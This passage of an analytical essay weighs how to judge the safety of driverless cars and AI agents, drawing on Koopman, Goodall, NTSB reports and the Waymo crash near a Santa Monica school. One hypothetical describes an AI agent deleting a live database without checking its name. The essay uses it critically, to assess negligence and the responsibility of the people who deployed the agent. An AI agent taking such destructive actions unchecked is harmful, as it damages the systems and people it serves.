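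*Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) gives the example of a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives a harsher version, in which affluent robotaxi riders are perfectly safe but the risk to poorer pedestrians triples.

| Hypothetical case | Effect on deaths | Who is worse off |
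|---|---|---|
| Every remaining victim is a child at a school bus | Half as many in total | Children who take the bus |
| Rolling through stop signs causes every remaining pedestrian death | 90% fewer among pedestrians | Almost nobody |
| Goodall's car | 900 fewer in total | Pedestrians, with 100 more deaths |
| Koopman's affluent riders | About 17,400 fewer in total | Pedestrians, with about 15,000 more deaths |

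The stop-sign case differs from the others because nearly every pedestrian is safer than before. Someone who crosses at stop signs also crosses other streets, and the total risk of walking has fallen by nine-tenths. The system is still unacceptable because the maker could easily prevent the remaining deaths by programming the car to stop. The case comes from a real Tesla recall. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* describes software that Tesla designed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.

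### Consent and benefit

In the other three cases, the objection is *risk transfer*, where harm shifts from one group to another even though total harm falls. Whether a transfer is unfair depends a lot on who benefits.

Suppose Goodall's figures describe a country of 100 million people who all ride about the same amount as each other and walk about the same amount as each other. Each person's yearly risk of death falls by ten in a million in the car and rises by one in a million on foot. Most people would accept that trade. But someone who never rides in a car takes on the extra risk without agreeing to it or getting anything in return.

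Software can transfer risk in less obvious ways. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) discusses a patent for choosing a car's position within its lane. With a truck on one side and a small car on the other, the software could minimize total harm by keeping closer to the small car. Over millions of miles, this would transfer risk to drivers of small cars "without anyone's consent". People also edge away from trucks, but a company makes that choice for its whole fleet. Goodall thinks the public might accept the practice if companies disclosed and justified it, which seems about right for a risk this small.

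A 2020 report for the European Commission, which Koopman and Widen cite, sets a stricter standard: no category of road user should face more risk, even if total harm falls. How well that rule works depends on how one measures risk. In Goodall's American figures, buses kill twice as many people outside the vehicle per mile as cars do. But a bus that replaces more than two cars still makes the street safer for pedestrians. A regulator should therefore consider each group's total risk, not only deaths per vehicle mile.

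Little evidence so far suggests that Waymo's cars have shifted risk onto people outside them. By the company's count, injuries to pedestrians and cyclists have fallen by more than injuries overall. Some local patterns are harder to interpret. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents recorded by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. The district also has some of the city's busiest emergency crews, so the number shows a shift in risk only if it is high relative to the amount of emergency work and robotaxi driving there.

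### A good record does not excuse a careless act

Negligence means taking less care than a person of ordinary prudence would in the same circumstances. Courts judge it one act at a time. As Koopman and Widen put it, someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A drunk driver who runs a red light after forty years of perfect driving is still guilty, though that record may earn a lighter sentence.

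The same applies to errors within a risk budget. If an online shop's agent wrongly refuses a $400 refund, the shop still owes the customer $400, even if the agent has used only half of its risk budget that month.

Koopman and Widen would judge machines by applying a *reasonable-driver test* to each crash. The manufacturer would be responsible for any harm that an attentive, unimpaired person would have avoided.

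This test can be stricter than a comparison with nearby drivers. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the incident in Austin in which a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo that a bus's signals were off. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus, but it and five vehicles driven by people then passed the bus. All six broke the law, although the Waymo compares fairly well with the other five, and none of the five drivers could use the others' violations as a defense.

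Driving around school buses may also be a real case where a car that is safer on average does worse than people. Koopman (2026), in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, says the available data suggest that Waymo's cars are perhaps ten times worse than people in this situation. Waymo has said it is confident that its cars are better. It also says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

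Avoiding legal blame isn't enough either. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that are rear-ended twice as often as human-driven cars. The driver behind might be at fault every time, but the robotaxis' sudden braking would still cause crashes. Koopman and Widen therefore want companies to beat human drivers both on total crashes and on crashes that are their cars' fault.

### A child near a school

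On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. It was going 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. The girl got out of a car in a line of traffic, then ran into the street between two vehicles. She reported minor injuries.

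In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), Waymo says the car braked to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), the company used a computer model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car has more than five times as much kinetic energy at 14 mph as at 6, so if the model is right, the Waymo's faster reaction made the impact much less forceful.

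Koopman objects that the model covers only what happens after the child appears. A careful driver would have slowed down earlier, because children often run out from between cars at school drop-off. NHTSA's federal investigation raises a similar issue, as the agency will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the time and place (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

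A slightly lower speed would probably have prevented the collision. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls in proportion to the distance it covers. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to about 6, so it could have stopped in the same distance from √(17² − 6²), or about 16 mph. A person reacts more slowly and would have had to be going about 14 mph to stop in time, assuming hard braking and a reaction time of around a second.

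So the test is whether a careful person would have been driving about 3 mph slower than the Waymo, which was already well below the speed limit. They probably would have, because the car had just stopped at the school and was passing a line of vehicles dropping off children. Slowing to 10 mph for the next 300 feet would have added about eight seconds to its trip.

People can drive more carefully when they have a reason to. In a large American study that filmed everyday driving, drivers with a child in the back seat crashed a third as often per mile as drivers overall, according to Goodall's figures. Some of that difference may come from when and where parents drive.

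### An agent that deletes a database

Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent to delete an old test database. The live database has a similar name, and the agent deletes that one without checking. A careful engineer would have spent a few seconds checking the name, so the agent fails the test, even if agents make this mistake less often than the company's engineers do.

Now suppose the agent did check, but somebody had labelled the live database as a test database. A careful engineer might well have made the same mistake, so the agent passes, and the fault lies with whoever mislabelled the database.

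The comparison with humans should also cover the people who set up the agent. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that when an agent deletes a live system, people have defined its permissions, designed its training and authorized its use. A careful manager wouldn't let a new employee delete live data with no backup and nobody checking. A manager who lets an agent do this is negligent for the same reason, even if the agent's error rate is low.

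### Should anyone refuse a net gain?

Turning down a safer system also harms people. In Goodall's example, protecting the 100 pedestrians by banning the car means that 1,000 occupants die.

Koopman's position is vulnerable to this reply because he treats each safety condition as a separate constraint, so a design that breaks even one is unacceptable, however well it does on the others. Suppose a car would cut yearly deaths from 40,000 to 5,000, but deaths among road workers would rise from 100 to 150. If there were no way to protect the workers, it would be very hard to defend rejecting the car, because that would save 50 workers a year but leave 35,000 more people dead overall.

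Usually, though, regulators can prevent the unacceptable harm and keep most of the benefit. Koopman imagines deaths falling from 40,000 to 10,000, but with every remaining victim a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding driverless car that ran a red light. He says that people who treat any objection to this as a demand for perfection are deflecting reasonable concerns. He is right, because regulators have options besides accepting this fleet or the old death toll. They could keep the cars out of school zones until they obey traffic lights, and most of the 30,000 people would still be saved.

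The reply is therefore a good argument against an absolute veto, but a company still has to fix a danger or keep its cars away from it. If a repair would take years and no narrower restriction would work, the regulator has to weigh the two groups' losses. A small extra risk to one group shouldn't outweigh an enormous benefit to everyone else.

*Better Than Whom?* (2026), an essay by a supporter of driverless cars in the newsletter Changing Lanes, considers the related worry that more people will die waiting for driverless cars if regulators require them to drive as carefully as a good professional driver. The essay answers that such a car would replace drunk and distracted drivers too. But it can't replace them until somebody builds it, so the wait would still lead to more deaths.

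### Does judging each crash bring back the zero-error standard?

The law compares drivers to a hypothetical reasonable driver who never has a lapse. Every real driver has lapses, so a machine that must match the reasonable driver in every case is held to a standard that no person meets over a lifetime.

Suppose a typical person causes one negligent crash every 500,000 miles, or about one in 40 years of driving. A fleet that is ten times better and drives 200 million miles a year will still cause about 40 a year. Anyone who judges the fleet only by those 40 crashes will see one driver being careless again and again, and will miss the 360 additional crashes that people would have caused over the same distance.

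The consequences of failing the negligence test matter a great deal. A person who carelessly dents another car normally pays through an insurer and keeps driving. If a robotaxi company also pays and keeps operating, it is treated the same way as that driver. If each negligent crash is grounds for a ban, the company is again held to a zero-error standard for every error that a careful person would have avoided.

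Koopman and Widen ask for "vanishingly small" amounts of negligent driving, which allows some. Koopman's later essay is stricter. One of its conditions is that a car never do anything for which a human driver could lose their license. A fleet that drives billions of miles will probably do something that bad eventually, even if it does so far less often than people. Koopman acknowledges that counting license points is complicated when thousands of cars share one driver. Counting serious violations per mile, and acting separately on any fault that keeps recurring, would solve much of the problem.

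Hindsight is another danger. The Santa Monica calculation gave a speed at which the crash wouldn't have happened, but a similar calculation could be done for almost any crash. *Better Than Whom?* argues that if investigators define reasonable driving only after a crash, they can always blame the machine. Companies might respond by keeping their cars away from complicated streets, even where the cars would be safer than human drivers.

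According to the essay, hindsight doesn't explain the criticism of the Santa Monica crash, because the children, the crossing guard and the line of cars were all visible beforehand. Aviation and medicine review mistakes without blaming someone for every bad outcome. For obvious dangers such as school zones and construction sites, the essay proposes clear rules written in advance. In other situations, companies would have to disclose what the car perceived and did, and regulators would commit to not treating a bad outcome as proof of fault.

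This is a good compromise. If a rule had set a maximum speed for driverless cars near schools at drop-off time, Waymo would have known what was required, and investigators could have checked compliance without imagining what a human driver would have done. The reasonable-driver test would then apply only to situations that no rule covers.

### Can compensation make a risk transfer fair?

In Goodall's example, the people who gain could easily afford to protect those who lose. His 2016 paper cites the US transport department's value of $9.4 million for preventing one death. At that value, saving the 1,000 occupants is worth $9.4 billion, and preventing 100 pedestrian deaths is worth $940 million. If a tax on the new cars paid for crossings and street lights that saved 100 pedestrians, pedestrians would be no worse off and the 1,000 occupants would still live.

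Paying victims afterwards is a weaker answer. Goodall warns that the $9.4 million figure doesn't mean someone can pay that amount and then legally kill a person. According to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), the pedestrian dragged by a Cruise robotaxi in 2023 received a settlement of roughly $10 million. The victim deserved compensation, but the settlement didn't fix the software or make Cruise's account of the crash more honest.

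Compensation can address the complaint about unequal benefits, especially if the people at risk receive it before anyone gets hurt, but it doesn't justify keeping a fault that the company could fix.

### Who answers for the error?

After a serious mistake, an employer can question an employee, retrain them or fire them, and a court can punish them. Some of this carries over to machines, since a car's recordings are often better evidence than a driver's memory, and engineers can change every copy of its software. *Better Than Whom?* reasonably points out that we would also inspect drivers' thoughts after a crash if we could. But punishing a machine is pointless because it has no money or freedom to lose, so someone else has to answer for what it does.

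Medsker and Virmani worry that nobody will be held responsible when an AI agent causes harm. Several companies may each control part of the agent, it may act too fast for people to step in, and much of the law is written as if a person made the decision. Calling the agent "autonomous" can also hide the human choices behind its behavior. They add that the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive.

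*Winning the Imitation Game* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) proposes a legal category for self-driving cars called the "computer driver". A court could find the computer driver negligent, just as it could a person, and the manufacturer would have to pay. A victim can already sue under product liability law, but that may require expensive proof of a software defect. Under negligence law, showing that the car ran a red light could be enough.

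Without a rule like this, the blame can fall on whichever person is nearest. Koopman and Widen imagine a car that kills a pedestrian while its owner sleeps in a seat the manufacturer designed for napping, and the police arrest the owner. They borrow the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine. After Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, the test driver received probation in a plea deal, but prosecutors never charged the company. The driver deserved some blame, but Uber had set up a test program in which drivers were likely to stop paying attention.

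Responsibility is harder to assign when a person and a computer share control. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman recommend fixed rules for when responsibility passes from the computer to the human driver, so that a company can't use a confusing handover to escape liability. Offices need similar rules. An employee who has to approve 500 of an agent's actions in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, and the company shouldn't be able to blame the employee for missing a bad one.

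Another option is *strict liability*, which makes a company pay for the harm its machine causes even if nobody was careless. It suits AI agents quite well because the victim may be unable to find out which company made the mistake. The business that used the agent could pay first, then recover the money from the developer if the model was at fault. Employers already have to pay for much of the harm their employees carelessly cause at work, so this wouldn't be a big change.

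Liability also rewards a company for causing less harm. Suppose claims against human drivers cost 10 cents a mile. A fleet that causes 80% fewer crashes of the same kind would pay 2 cents, or 4 cents if strict liability doubled its costs. That advantage would disappear if courts awarded five times as much against companies as against people. The fleet would then pay 10 cents a mile under ordinary negligence law and 20 cents under strict liability.

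Insurance is necessary because some companies can't pay for the damage they might do. A startup with $5 million that causes $100 million of losses can pay its victims at most 5% of what it owes them, unless the law made it buy enough insurance. A very rich company may find it cheaper to keep paying claims than to fix a fault, so regulators still need the power to order a repair or take away a permit.
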